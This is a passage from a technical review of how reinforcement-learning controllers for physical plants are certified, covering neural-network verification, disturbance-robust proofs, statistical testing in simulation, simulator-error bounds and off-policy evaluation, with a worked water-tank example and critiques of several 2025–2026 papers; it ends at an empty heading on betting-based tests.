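Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give the best recent comparison of verification tools in *Closing the Loop*. They ran their own tool, CLIPPER, and five others on problems from a 2025 verification competition, using one workstation with a consumer graphics card. The table shows the eight problems in which the controller meets its specification.

| Task | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Time covered | Fastest proof |
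|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 2.4 s |
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 7.4 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 265.1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | None |
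| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | None |

Proof time depended heavily on the tool. On the car, the slowest successful tool took about four and a half hours. Proof time also depended on how the controller was trained, since the two navigation networks are the same size but had very different proof times. The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty, since no tool solved the docking problem, which has four states and linear dynamics.

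These problems are small compared with the controllers in the previous section. The policies at the TCV tokamak take 92 measurements as input, while the largest system with a successful proof in the table has six states. The starting sets are also narrow. For example, the car starts within a square 5 cm wide.

The proofs allow for almost no mismatch between the model and the plant. Of the eight problems, only the car includes any disturbance, a term of at most 0.0001 in the equation for its speed. The other seven assume the equations are exact. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced each continuous-time model with a step-by-step approximation, as the competition's organisers advised, so the results do not cover what happens between steps.

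A proof about a controller that uses a camera also needs a model of the images. For an emergency-braking system with only two states, distance and speed, researchers replaced the camera with a network that generates images from the distance. An earlier method left 38.7% of the state space undecided, and the new experiments on that part took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Any proof obtained this way is about generated images, which may differ from real ones.

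### Proofs that allow for mismatch

A proof can account for mismatch between the model and the plant if its conditions hold for every disturbance w in a bounded set. The proof then still holds for the plant as long as the difference between the two at each step stays in that set.

On the tank, demand that varies between 0.01 and 0.03 m³/s changes the error equation to eₜ₊₁ = ½eₜ + wₜ, where w can be up to ±5 cm. No V can now fall to zero, because demand keeps pushing the level away from the setpoint. But an error above 10 cm still shrinks, and an error below 10 cm can't grow past 10 cm. The guarantee is now that the level ends up within about 10 cm of the setpoint, rather than settling at it.

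Li and colleagues state a general version. Suppose that at each step

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + v,

where κ is the fraction of V that the controller removes and v is the most that a disturbance can add. The set of states with V ≤ ρ is then invariant if v/κ ≤ ρ. (They also require that the plant stays in the box where the verifier checked the condition.) With V equal to the size of the error, the tank has κ = ½ and v = 5 cm, so the smallest set that qualifies has ρ = 10 cm. The largest has ρ = 20 cm, because the pump reaches its limit beyond that.

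Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do the same in continuous time and let the size of the disturbance depend on the state. They require V to fall everywhere outside a small ball around the target, even when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. They trained and checked such functions for six simulated systems, including a cart-pole and a robot arm. They note that several earlier studies of neural Lyapunov functions assumed exact dynamics without disturbances.

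The engineer has to choose the set, and the choice has a cost in both directions:

| Demand allowed in the proof (m³/s) | Guarantee for the gentle policy |
|---|---|
| 0.015 to 0.025 | Error settles to within 5 cm, but real demand of 0.03 breaks the assumption |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | Error settles to within 10 cm |
| 0 to 0.04 | Error stays within 20 cm if it starts there |
| 0 to 0.05 | None is possible, because the pump supplies at most 0.04 |

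If the set is too small, the proof remains true but does not apply when the plant leaves the set. A larger set gives a weaker guarantee, and if the set is too large, no controller qualifies.

The same set of disturbances can also cover errors in the model. Suppose the gauge reads 5 cm too high and the area is 2.2 m². The gauge error makes the policy undershoot by 2.5 cm per step, and the area error changes each step by at most 1.4 cm. Adding both to the 5 cm from demand gives 8.9 cm, which guarantees an error of at most about 18 cm. The exact worst case is 15 cm. The bound is larger because it treats the area error as an arbitrary disturbance, when the area actually affects only how fast the level approaches its final value.

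A delay is even harder to cover with this proof. If new inflow arrives one step late, the difference between the old and new commands can move the level by up to 20 cm, but the proof allows for only 10 cm. The proof therefore fails, even though the level in the delayed tank still settles under the gentle policy. It is better to include the delay in the model by adding the last command as a state, but each extra state makes verification harder.

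None of these calculations shows that the chosen set is large enough for the real plant. That takes measurements, which a later section covers.

### A theorem for supervisory policies

Simulating every local loop beneath a supervisory policy makes training slow, so engineers may train on a reduced model in which each setpoint takes effect at once. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, ask how much safety this shortcut can cost. ("Zero-shot" means that the policy receives no further training after the move.)

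They split the plant into an outer state, which the safety limits apply to, and an inner state, which the local loop controls. On the tank, the level would be the outer state and the actual inflow the inner state. The policy would choose an inflow setpoint, and a local loop would move the valve to reach it. Over a run of T steps, the theorem gives

safe probability ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

| Symbol | Meaning |
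|---|---|
| δ | Limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per run on the reduced model |
| e₀ | Average distance between the inner state and its setpoint at the start |
| α | Fraction of that distance that remains after one step, between 0 and 1 |
| β | Distance added per unit of change in the setpoint |
| D | Limit on the average setpoint changes, added up over the whole run |
| L | How far one unit of tracking error can shift the probabilities of the next outer state |

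The shift in L is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

The proof starts with the reduced model, where the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. On the full plant, the inner state differs from its setpoint by a tracking error, and each unit of this error changes the probabilities of the next outer state by at most L. The initial error shrinks by a factor of α per step, so it contributes at most e₀(1 + α + α² + …) = e₀/(1 − α) over the run. Each setpoint change adds an error that shrinks in the same way, and together these errors contribute at most βD/(1 − α). The probability of a safe run therefore differs between the reduced model and the full plant by at most L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

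One step in the published proof bounds the mismatch for the worst possible setpoint by the average tracking error, but this bound doesn't hold in general. Averaging the mismatch over the setpoints the policy chooses fixes the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

Suppose δ = 0.01, L = 0.05, e₀ = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The bound then depends on the speed of the local loop and on how much the policy moves its setpoints:

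| | D = 0.5 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast loop, α = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Slow loop, α = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Rabiei and colleagues suggest compensating for poor tracking by training with a stricter δ. That would help very little in this example, because with the slow loop and D = 0.5, even a policy that never failed on the reduced model would have a bound of only 0.90. A faster loop or steadier setpoints would help much more.

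Because D adds up changes over the whole run, the bound weakens as the run gets longer, so the theorem suits a short manoeuvre better than a plant that runs for months. If the setpoint moves by 0.01 per step on average, D reaches 0.5 after 50 steps and 5 after 500. With the tank's 10-second steps, the bound reaches zero after about 2.6 hours for the slow loop and 13.6 hours for the fast one.

The most restrictive assumption is that the reduced model reproduces the outer dynamics exactly. Whenever the inner state equals its setpoint, the reduced model and the plant must give the same probabilities for the next outer state. A wrong tank area or an unmodelled leak breaks this assumption, however well the local loop tracks. The same argument can cover such errors if they change the probabilities by at most ε per step, but the bound then falls by a further Tε over T steps. With ε = 0.001, this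 reduction is 0.05 over 50 steps and 0.5 over 500.

The theorem doesn't cover limits on the inner state either, such as a maximum flow through the valve.

### The quadrotor simulation

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The policy chose the thrust and the desired pitch angle. It was trained on a model in which the drone reaches that angle instantly, but in the full model a conventional controller had to turn the drone to it. The drone had to fly to a target on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot past the edge was a violation.

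The pitch controller was tested at different speeds and damping levels, with 100 starting conditions for each setting. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 rad/s or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less). Tracking errors were also largest in that region.

The pattern agrees with the theorem's prediction that better tracking makes the transfer safer, but it does not test the bound itself, because the team never calculated L, α, β or D for the quadrotor. No finite L exists for the published equations, which contain no random noise. Without noise, two slightly different pitch angles lead with certainty to two different next states, and the total variation distance between them is 1 however small the difference. Noise makes L finite, but L grows as the noise shrinks, so the theorem's guarantees are weakest for the most predictable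 plants.

The training also used a looser limit than the theorem requires. The theorem limits the expected number of unsafe steps in a run to δ. The training program divided the number of unsafe steps by the length of the run before comparing it with δ = 0.025, so a run of 200 steps could contain five unsafe ones and still meet the limit. With a good pitch controller, the policy did much better than this limit and had no failures in 100 runs, but at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

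## What can testing in simulation certify?

Testing needs only a working simulator, whereas the proofs in the previous section need equations that a verifier can analyse and have so far worked only for small systems. Engineers run the policy in the simulator many times under randomly drawn conditions, count the violations, and use the count to calculate a statistical guarantee.

### The zero-failure rule

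Suppose a policy breaks a limit in a fraction p of the simulator's random scenarios. It gets through N independent runs without a violation with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than some bound ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^N. An engineer who certifies that p is at most ε after N clean runs therefore issues a false certificate with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. For a confidence of 1 − δ, N must satisfy

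(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Bound on the violation probability, ε | Clean runs for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) | Clean runs for 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Cutting the violation bound to a tenth requires ten times as many runs, while cutting the risk of a false certificate by the same factor requires only 50% more. Each run on the water tank lasts a day, so 6,905 runs would take 19 years of real operation. Engineers therefore do them in a simulator.

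The number of simulation runs needed for a statistical guarantee doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network. *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees* (Esposito, Leva and colleagues, 2025) reports obtaining such guarantees for a model with 1,276 equations and 152 continuous states within a few hours on an ordinary workstation.

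The test is hard to pass. A policy with a violation probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% bound, has only about an even chance of completing all 688 runs without a violation. Engineers can allow one violation if they decide this beforehand, but the test then takes 920 runs.

The violation probability applies only to the simulator's mix of scenarios. Suppose the tank policy breaks a limit whenever the level gauge drops out, and only then, and the simulator includes a dropout in one run in 1,000. A 1% certificate is then correct for the simulator. But if the real gauge drops out once every 20 days, the real tank breaks its limits on 5% of days.

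### Testing again after a failure

Computer scientists call this kind of testing statistical model checking. It also helps training, because every failed run is a counterexample that the policy can learn from. The program in *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) trains a policy on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on fresh random ones. If the test finds violations, the program adds the scenarios where they occurred to the training set and starts again, until a policy passes.

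They also tested 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, with ε and δ both set to 1%, and 19 failed. The developers had trained those policies for a high average reward, which a policy can achieve despite rare falls.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee, because each test is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck. If the program runs K tests, the chance of a false certificate can reach Kδ, so ten tests at 99% confidence could have a combined risk of 10%. The same applies if an engineer tests ten candidates and deploys whichever one passes. Dividing δ among the tests corrects for this. For 20 tests with a 1% bound and a combined δ of 0.001, each test needs 986 clean runs instead of 688.

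The 99% confidence reported for SMC-ES applies only to the final test. In practice the margin is large, because a policy had to pass well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios, more than the 459 that the zero-failure rule requires. A policy that fails 1% of the time would have a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so even across 200 such tests, the combined risk of accepting one would be below 1%.

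### Enlarging the tested region

A certificate must also specify which starting states it covers. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) lets the program find the largest region it can certify, and applies the method to a cart-pole and a quadrotor with 12 states.

1. The program starts with a simplified linear model and computes a linear controller together with an ellipsoid of states that a Lyapunov function shows to be invariant.
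2. It trains a neural policy on scenarios that start inside the ellipsoid. At each step it adds random changes to the network's weights, runs the altered policies, and moves the weights towards those that scored better.
3. It tests the policy on random starting states and disturbances, adds any counterexamples to the training scenarios, and retrains until the policy passes with ε and δ at 1%.
4. It stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the training and testing. If no policy passes, it goes back to the last certified one and stops stretching that axis.

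The program finishes when it can't stretch any axis further. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting ellipsoid for the cart-pole and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, then each axis grew by about 57% on average in both cases, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because its ellipsoid has 12 axes while the cart-pole's has four.

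The two regions also come with different guarantees. Inside the small ellipsoid, the linear controller has a deterministic guarantee, but only for a linear model without disturbances. Inside the large one, the neural policy has a statistical guarantee for a more realistic simulator. The statistical guarantee can hold even if the policy always fails from a pocket of states filling up to about 1% of the region, so a plant that often started in such a pocket would often fail.

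### The hardware trials

Curcio and colleagues then ran their policies on a real cart-pole and quadrotor. They compared these policies only with the linear controller, because none of the reinforcement-learning policies had passed the simulated test. They trained one neural policy with random noise added to its measurements and commands, and another without.

On the cart-pole, the policy trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds from three starting positions. The policy trained without noise took 14 to 19 seconds, and the linear controller took nearly the whole 20-second run. Both neural policies had passed the same test at the same bounds, so the certificate did not reflect the tenfold difference in their settling times. On the quadrotor, the policy trained with noise had the lowest tracking error, with or without a large fan blowing at the drone, while the linear controller failed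 with the fan on.

Curcio and colleagues also propose the size of the certified region as a measure of readiness for deployment. To support this, they compared policies from the first and last rounds of enlargement. On the cart-pole, the first-round policy trained without noise could not balance the pole, and the one trained with noise was less steady than its final version. On the quadrotor, both first-round policies failed, but the team ran this comparison only in Gazebo, a second and more detailed simulator. The final policies had also trained for longer, which may explain the improvement better than region size does.

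*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, provides contrary evidence. It compares plain neural policies with policies that add a learned correction to a fixed linear controller. On the quadrotor, all ten combined policies passed the simulated test, compared with seven of the ten plain ones. The combined policies also had larger certified regions on average. For each of two control rates, the team then tested the best-scoring policy of each type on the real drone. The plain policies completed the course, but the combined ones crashed at both rates.

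Cao and colleagues blame the fixed linear controller, which depends on an approximate model of the drone. Tests in Gazebo didn't reveal the problem either, because the mismatch between the two simulators was small enough that the combined policies did better there than the plain ones. Region size can therefore show progress within one training method, but it is a poor basis for choosing between designs.

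### DEPLOY-RL

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, apply statistical testing to process plants. Their method takes a trained policy and decides whether to deploy it, reject it or abstain. It starts from a deployment contract, which specifies four things:

- the distribution of operating conditions, here 70% normal and 30% stressed by sensor noise, delays, drift or other disturbances;
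- the highest acceptable failure probability, 5%;
- the risk level for the statistical guarantee, 10%;
- the conventional controller that runs the plant if the method abstains.

A policy fails in a scenario when its score drops below 0.8. The score starts at 1 and loses points for the rate of limit violations (weight 0.5), the severity of the worst cases (0.3) and slow recovery (0.2). The first term subtracts only 0.05 for a 10% violation rate, so a policy can break limits in a scenario without failing it. Under this method, a policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the contract's scenarios.

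The first stage looks for the boundary between the conditions the policy can handle and those it can't. Random tests waste most of their runs far from this boundary. DEPLOY-RL fits a statistical model that predicts the score μ(x) at untested conditions x, together with an uncertainty σ(x). It then runs the simulator where

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

is largest. The first term favours conditions near the boundary, the second favours conditions where the model is unsure, and w(x) favours conditions that are common under the contract. The constants β and γ set the balance. This took 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for the most economical alternative and 280 to 320 for two others.

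A neural network, called the certifier, turns the results into a risk rating r between 0 and 1. The certifier may be wrong, so the second stage measures its errors on 500 other policies. The method checks whether each policy is unsafe by running it on fresh scenarios from the contract, because the boundary search deliberately picks difficult ones. A safe policy gets an error score of 0 and an unsafe one gets 1 − r, so the score is high when the certifier gave an unsafe policy a low risk rating. The correction q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. This procedure, called conformal calibration, ensures that a new policy from the same source has at most a 10% probability of an error score above q.

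| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| r + q ≤ 0.05 | Deploy |
| r > 0.05 | Reject |
| Anything else | Abstain and use the conventional controller |

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a digital twin of a papermaking line (a simulator fitted to that line) and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark model of a chemical plant. Averaged over both, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. DEPLOY-RL reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8%. When the team adjusted the methods so that each decided on 85% of policies, the gap in the unsafe share narrowed to 4.8% against 7.2%, and the closest competitor was a different method.

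### What the DEPLOY-RL guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that the probability of a randomly drawn policy being both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%. The 4.4% is the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. An operator about to connect a policy to a plant cares about this share, but nothing guarantees it. If the method deployed half of all policies, a fifth of the deployed ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee, and if it deployed one policy in ten, all the deployed ones could be unsafe.

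The correction q also tends to be either zero or too large for the rule to deploy any policy. The rule can deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05. An unsafe calibration policy has a score above 0.05 whenever its rating is below 0.95. If there are 50 such policies among the 500, the 451st smallest score is above 0.05 and the rule can't deploy anything. If 49 or fewer calibration policies are unsafe, at least 451 scores are zero, so q is also zero and the rule uses the certifier's ratings without correction.

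The rule can block every deployment even when the certifier is accurate. Suppose the certifier rated each policy at its true failure rate. A policy that fails in 20% of scenarios would be rated 0.20 and correctly rejected, but its error score would be 0.80. With fifty such policies in the calibration set, the rule would block every policy, including perfectly safe ones. The rule works only if the certifier rates most unsafe policies close to 1, however often they fail.

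The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies, as if drawn at random. An engineer who trains 20 policies and submits the most promising one breaks this assumption, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

The zero-failure rule would give a simpler guarantee. After 135 runs drawn from the contract without a failure, an engineer could certify with 99.9% confidence that one particular policy meets the 5% limit. This takes fewer runs than the boundary search and needs no calibration policies. However, a policy with a 2% failure rate, which is acceptable under the contract, would pass only about 7% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures would solve this.

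Jang and colleagues describe their guarantees as relative to the simulator. In simulated tests where the operating conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe policies among those deployed rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, the share was 19.4%, or 9.2% if the method kept recalibrating.

### Choosing among trained policies

Training usually produces many candidate policies. The reward still fluctuates after it levels off, and each saved version of the network is a slightly different policy with a similar score. According to *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), engineers usually choose among these policies by trial and error on the hardware.

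Khor and Weng instead rank the policies by a pessimistic version of their simulated reward. They record how often each policy visits each state in the simulator. They then shift the weights of those states to make the average reward as low as possible, within a limit k on how far the weights may move. For small k, the result is

worst-case reward = average reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward,

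so the method penalises policies whose reward varies a lot. For example, policy A earns 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, and policy B always earns 0.88. A has the higher average, 0.90. With k = 0.1, A's worst case is about 0.81 and B's is still 0.88, so the method prefers B.

Khor and Weng claim to prove that the worst-case ranking is always at least as reliable as the ordinary one. The example contradicts this. If the real system behaves exactly like the simulator, A is better, and only the ordinary ranking puts A first. The error is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that the reweighting always reduces the variance of the reward. For policy A, it raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.16. The method is a reasonable rule of thumb but has no guarantee.

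Tests on a humanoid robot compared simulated and real rankings of policies, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings agree and −1 when they are opposite. For 13 policies stepping in place, the ordinary simulated reward had a correlation below 0.25 with the real ranking, while the worst-case reward reached 0.55 at the best value of k. For five policies walking over foam pads and baseballs, the ordinary ranking matched the real one exactly under one reward. Under another reward, which measured only stability, the ordinary ranking had a correlation of −0.3, and the worst-case version raised it to 0.3 or 0.9, depending on the simulation.

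These gains are uncertain because they depend on k, and Khor and Weng give no rule for setting it before the real ranking is known. With five policies, a random ordering has a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, even without any tuning of k. The low correlations of the ordinary reward still suggest that small differences in simulated reward between fully trained policies are a poor guide to which one will work best on the hardware.

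### What simulated runs can't detect

More runs make a rare simulated failure easier to find, but they don't reveal an error that every run shares. If the simulator leaves out some feature of the plant, the runs come out the same whether or not the plant has that feature, so they give no evidence about whether it does.

On the tank, the gentle policy keeps the simulated level within 10 cm of the setpoint if it starts there, so it would pass 688 such runs or any larger number. But if the real pump has worn and delivers at most 0.02 m³/s, a sustained demand of 0.03 m³/s drains the tank whatever the policy does. Engineers could add worn pumps to the simulated scenarios, but only if they thought of that possibility. Simulated tests can also miss problems caused by delays, sensor offsets and protective logic in the actuators if the simulator omits them.

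Let η be the largest amount by which the probability of any event over a whole run differs between the simulator and the plant. If the violation probability is at most ε in simulation, it is at most ε + η on the plant. With η at 5%, 688 simulated runs without a violation give a bound of 6% for the plant. A hundred times as many runs would lower that bound only to about 5.01%.

Engineers therefore have to bound the simulator's error separately. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives such a bound for each state and action, with its own confidence level. Bounding the error for a real plant requires measurements from that plant.

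## What can data from the real plant certify before the new controller takes over?

While engineers prepare a new policy, called the candidate, the incumbent controller usually keeps running the plant and producing data. Engineers can use this data to measure the simulator's error, then check the candidate against a simulator that allows for that error. Alternatively, they can use the data to estimate how the candidate would have performed, without relying on the simulator.

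### Measuring the simulator's error

An early method comes from Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. On the water tank, it would work like this:

1. Bring the tank to a random level and command a random inflow.
2. Measure the level one step later and compare it with the model's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and call the largest error Λ.

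If the N samples are independent draws from one distribution, then with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new draw has an error of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the zero-failure rule, where a failure is an error above Λ. If the tank's area is really 2.2 m² and a meter measures the demand, the model's largest error is 1.4 cm, and Λ approaches 1.4 cm as N grows.

Akella and colleagues applied the method to small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. They modelled each robot as a point that moves forward and turns. They drove each robot to random positions and held each random command for a while, so that successive samples would be nearly independent. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave a bound Λ of 0.198, which covers 99.5% of draws at 95% confidence. The full set of 2,400 samples was consistent with this bound. For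 the four-legged robot, 100 samples gave a bound that covers 97% of draws.

They then added random disturbances of up to Λ to the model and looked for controllers that would, with 95% confidence, complete at least 99% of random obstacle courses. On the hardware, the chosen controllers completed every run, at least 40 with the wheeled robots and 10 with the four-legged one. At 95% confidence, 40 and 10 runs without a failure are still consistent with failure rates of up to 7% and 26%, respectively.

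### Carrying a guarantee over to the plant

A proof that holds for every disturbance in a set also holds for the plant if the set includes the simulator's measured error, because the plant's next state is then always one that the proof covers.

For the gentle tank policy, which halves the gap between the level and the setpoint at each step, the model error adds 1.4 cm to the 5 cm from changing demand. Once the real tank's level is within 2 × 6.4 = 12.8 cm of the setpoint, it stays there as long as the model error never exceeds 1.4 cm.

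A bound estimated from samples can still be exceeded. If it covers 99.5% of steps, about one step in 200 may exceed it, and the robots' obstacle courses lasted up to 200 steps. If exceedances occurred independently at that rate, 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one. For a 99% chance of running the tank for a whole day without one, ε, the allowed fraction of steps above the bound, would have to be about one in a million. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes 2.6 million samples, or 300 days of measurements taken every 10 seconds.

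The bound also applies only to states and commands drawn the same way as in the experiment. A candidate controller that often runs close to a limit may visit states that were rare in the samples. Engineers can seldom send random commands to an operating plant, so most of their data comes from the incumbent's normal operation. Those records leave out conditions that the incumbent avoids, and consecutive records are not independent.

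Testing with random disturbances can also underestimate the error, because random disturbances partly cancel out, while a leak or a faulty gauge always pushes in the same direction. Under the gentle policy, random disturbances between −5 and 5 cm produce a typical error of 3.3 cm, but a constant disturbance of 5 cm produces an error of 10 cm. A proof over the whole disturbance set covers both random and constant disturbances.

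### Error bounds that depend on the state and action

A constant bound on the model's error has to cover the worst state and command, even if the model is accurate elsewhere. The error caused by the model's wrong value for the tank's area is proportional to the net flow, so it disappears when inflow matches demand. If demand is steady at 0.02 m³/s, a bound proportional to the net flow is enough to prove that the level settles at the setpoint under the gentle policy. A constant bound would have to be 0.9 cm, which proves only that the level ends up within 1.8 cm of the setpoint.

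Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compute a variable bound of this kind, which they call a simulation-gap function. They compare a simple equation model with a detailed simulator that stands in for the real system. Their sample states are so closely spaced that every state lies within a distance r of one. For each sample state and each possible command, they run both versions for one step and record the difference. They then fit a function b(x, u) that is at least as large as every recorded difference, and add a margin for the states in between:

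error at state x and command u ≤ b(x, u) + Lr.

L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the error and the fitted function can change between neighbouring states. If L is correct, the bound is deterministic and holds everywhere. But L is estimated from data, and if the estimate is too low, the bound can fail between samples. Equipment that switches abruptly, such as protective logic that closes a valve at a threshold, may have no finite L.

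In one example, a simulated pendulum had two state variables and 25 possible torques. Reducing r from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest error bound for the pendulum's speed from 0.203 to 0.056 rad/s per step. A square grid that fine has about 41,500 states, so testing every torque at each state takes about a million one-step tests. Unlike a simulator, a real plant can't be started exactly at each state, and every additional state variable multiplies the number of tests.

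In the detailed simulator, the pendulum left its permitted range when the controller was designed for the pendulum's equations alone. It stayed inside when the design also included the error bound, although the invariant set was smaller. A later version, in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), uses a neural network as the fitted function.

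*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to simulators with random noise. Its method repeats each one-step test 1,000 times and bounds the error in the average next state, assuming a limit on the variance. In simulations of the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the controller designed with the older bound hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the one designed with the new bound hit none.

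The 95.95% guarantee stated for the TurtleBot covers only the expected path. Individual runs can hit obstacles on either side even if their average path is clear. The proof also establishes its probability for only one state and command at a time, while a run passes through many.

The published bounds are also too large to support the guarantees. The TurtleBot can move at most 1 cm in one 0.01-second step, but the bound on its position error is about 11 cm. If the model were wrong by that much in the worst direction, no controller could reliably steer around an obstacle. Similarly, the 2024 pendulum's motor and gravity together can change its speed by at most 0.033 rad/s per step, but the published error bound is at least 0.045 throughout the permitted range. The controllers presumably worked in simulation because the actual errors were much smaller than the bounds.

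Of these methods, only the one by Akella and colleagues used measurements from real hardware. The simulation-gap functions bound the difference between two models, and the 2026 work leaves measurements of a real system to future research.

### Estimating a candidate's cost from old records

If the current controller sometimes takes the actions that the new controller would take, the plant's records already show what those actions do. Importance sampling gives more weight to the records that the new controller would have produced more often than the current one.

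Suppose the current controller picks a high pump setting 20% of the time and a low setting otherwise. The high setting breaks a limit in 10% of cases, and the low setting never does. The new controller would choose the high setting 40% of the time. In 1,000 records from the current controller, the high setting appears about 200 times, with 20 violations. Each violation gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, because the new controller would choose the high setting twice as often. The estimated violation rate is 20 × 2/1,000 = 4%, which is the correct rate for the new controller even though it has never run.

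In a run with many steps, each action affects what happens later. The weight at step t is therefore a product of ratios:

ρₜ = π_new(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀) × … × π_new(aₜ|sₜ)/π_old(aₜ|sₜ),

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The probabilities of the plant's own responses would appear above and below the line and cancel, so the method needs no plant model. It does need the exact action probabilities of both policies.

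The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the variance of these products can grow without limit as runs get longer, so a reliable test has to allow for the uncertainty in the estimate.

### High-confidence policy improvement

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses data recorded under other policies to calculate a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected reward. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, bases a deployment rule on this bound. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ. The researchers tested it on two small simulated tasks and on digital marketing data.

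*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) explains that calling a policy "safe" in this sense expresses a belief based on the data, not a property of the policy itself.

Some versions use Student's t-test, which needs less data but assumes that the average of the weighted results follows a roughly normal distribution. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the t-test to safety costs. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also uses it, but notes that Thomas and colleagues called policies approved by this test "semi-safe" because the assumption may be false.

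A t-test can be misleading when rare runs carry large weights. If one run in 1,000 has a weighted cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of zero, the true average is 1. A sample of 100 runs will include no high-cost runs about 90% of the time, and the t-test then gives an average of zero with no uncertainty. Bounds that hold for any distribution avoid this error but need much more data.

The risk of a false approval adds up over repeated updates, as it does over repeated tests in simulation. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the published bound on this risk over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

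### How Dejavu tests a candidate

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, a method that removes this limit on the number of updates. Dejavu trains candidate controllers in a simulator but tests them only on data recorded while the incumbent controller ran the plant. A bad simulator produces candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass, but does not make the test less reliable.

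The user defines a cost cₜ for each step, for example 1 when the plant is outside its limits and 0 otherwise. A policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost, the average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, is at most a limit ℓ. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later costs count less. For each recorded run of H steps, Dejavu calculates

X = Σ γᵗ min(ρₜ, ρ_max) cₜ, summed over t from 0 to H − 1.

Clipping the weights at ρ_max gives X a largest possible value, w, which the statistical test needs. X leaves out costs after step H, so the method adds the most they could contribute, γ^H c_max/(1 − γ), where c_max is the highest cost per step.

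Clipping can only lower the estimated cost, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. The guarantee therefore assumes that no weight exceeds ρ_max, which is hard to meet over long runs. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the incumbent to take each recorded action, the weight grows to about 130 over 100 steps. The benchmarks used a ρ_max of about 2.7, which the weight in this example would exceed after 21 steps. To keep the weights small, the training program penalises candidates for differing from the incumbent.

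### Betting against an unsafe candidate

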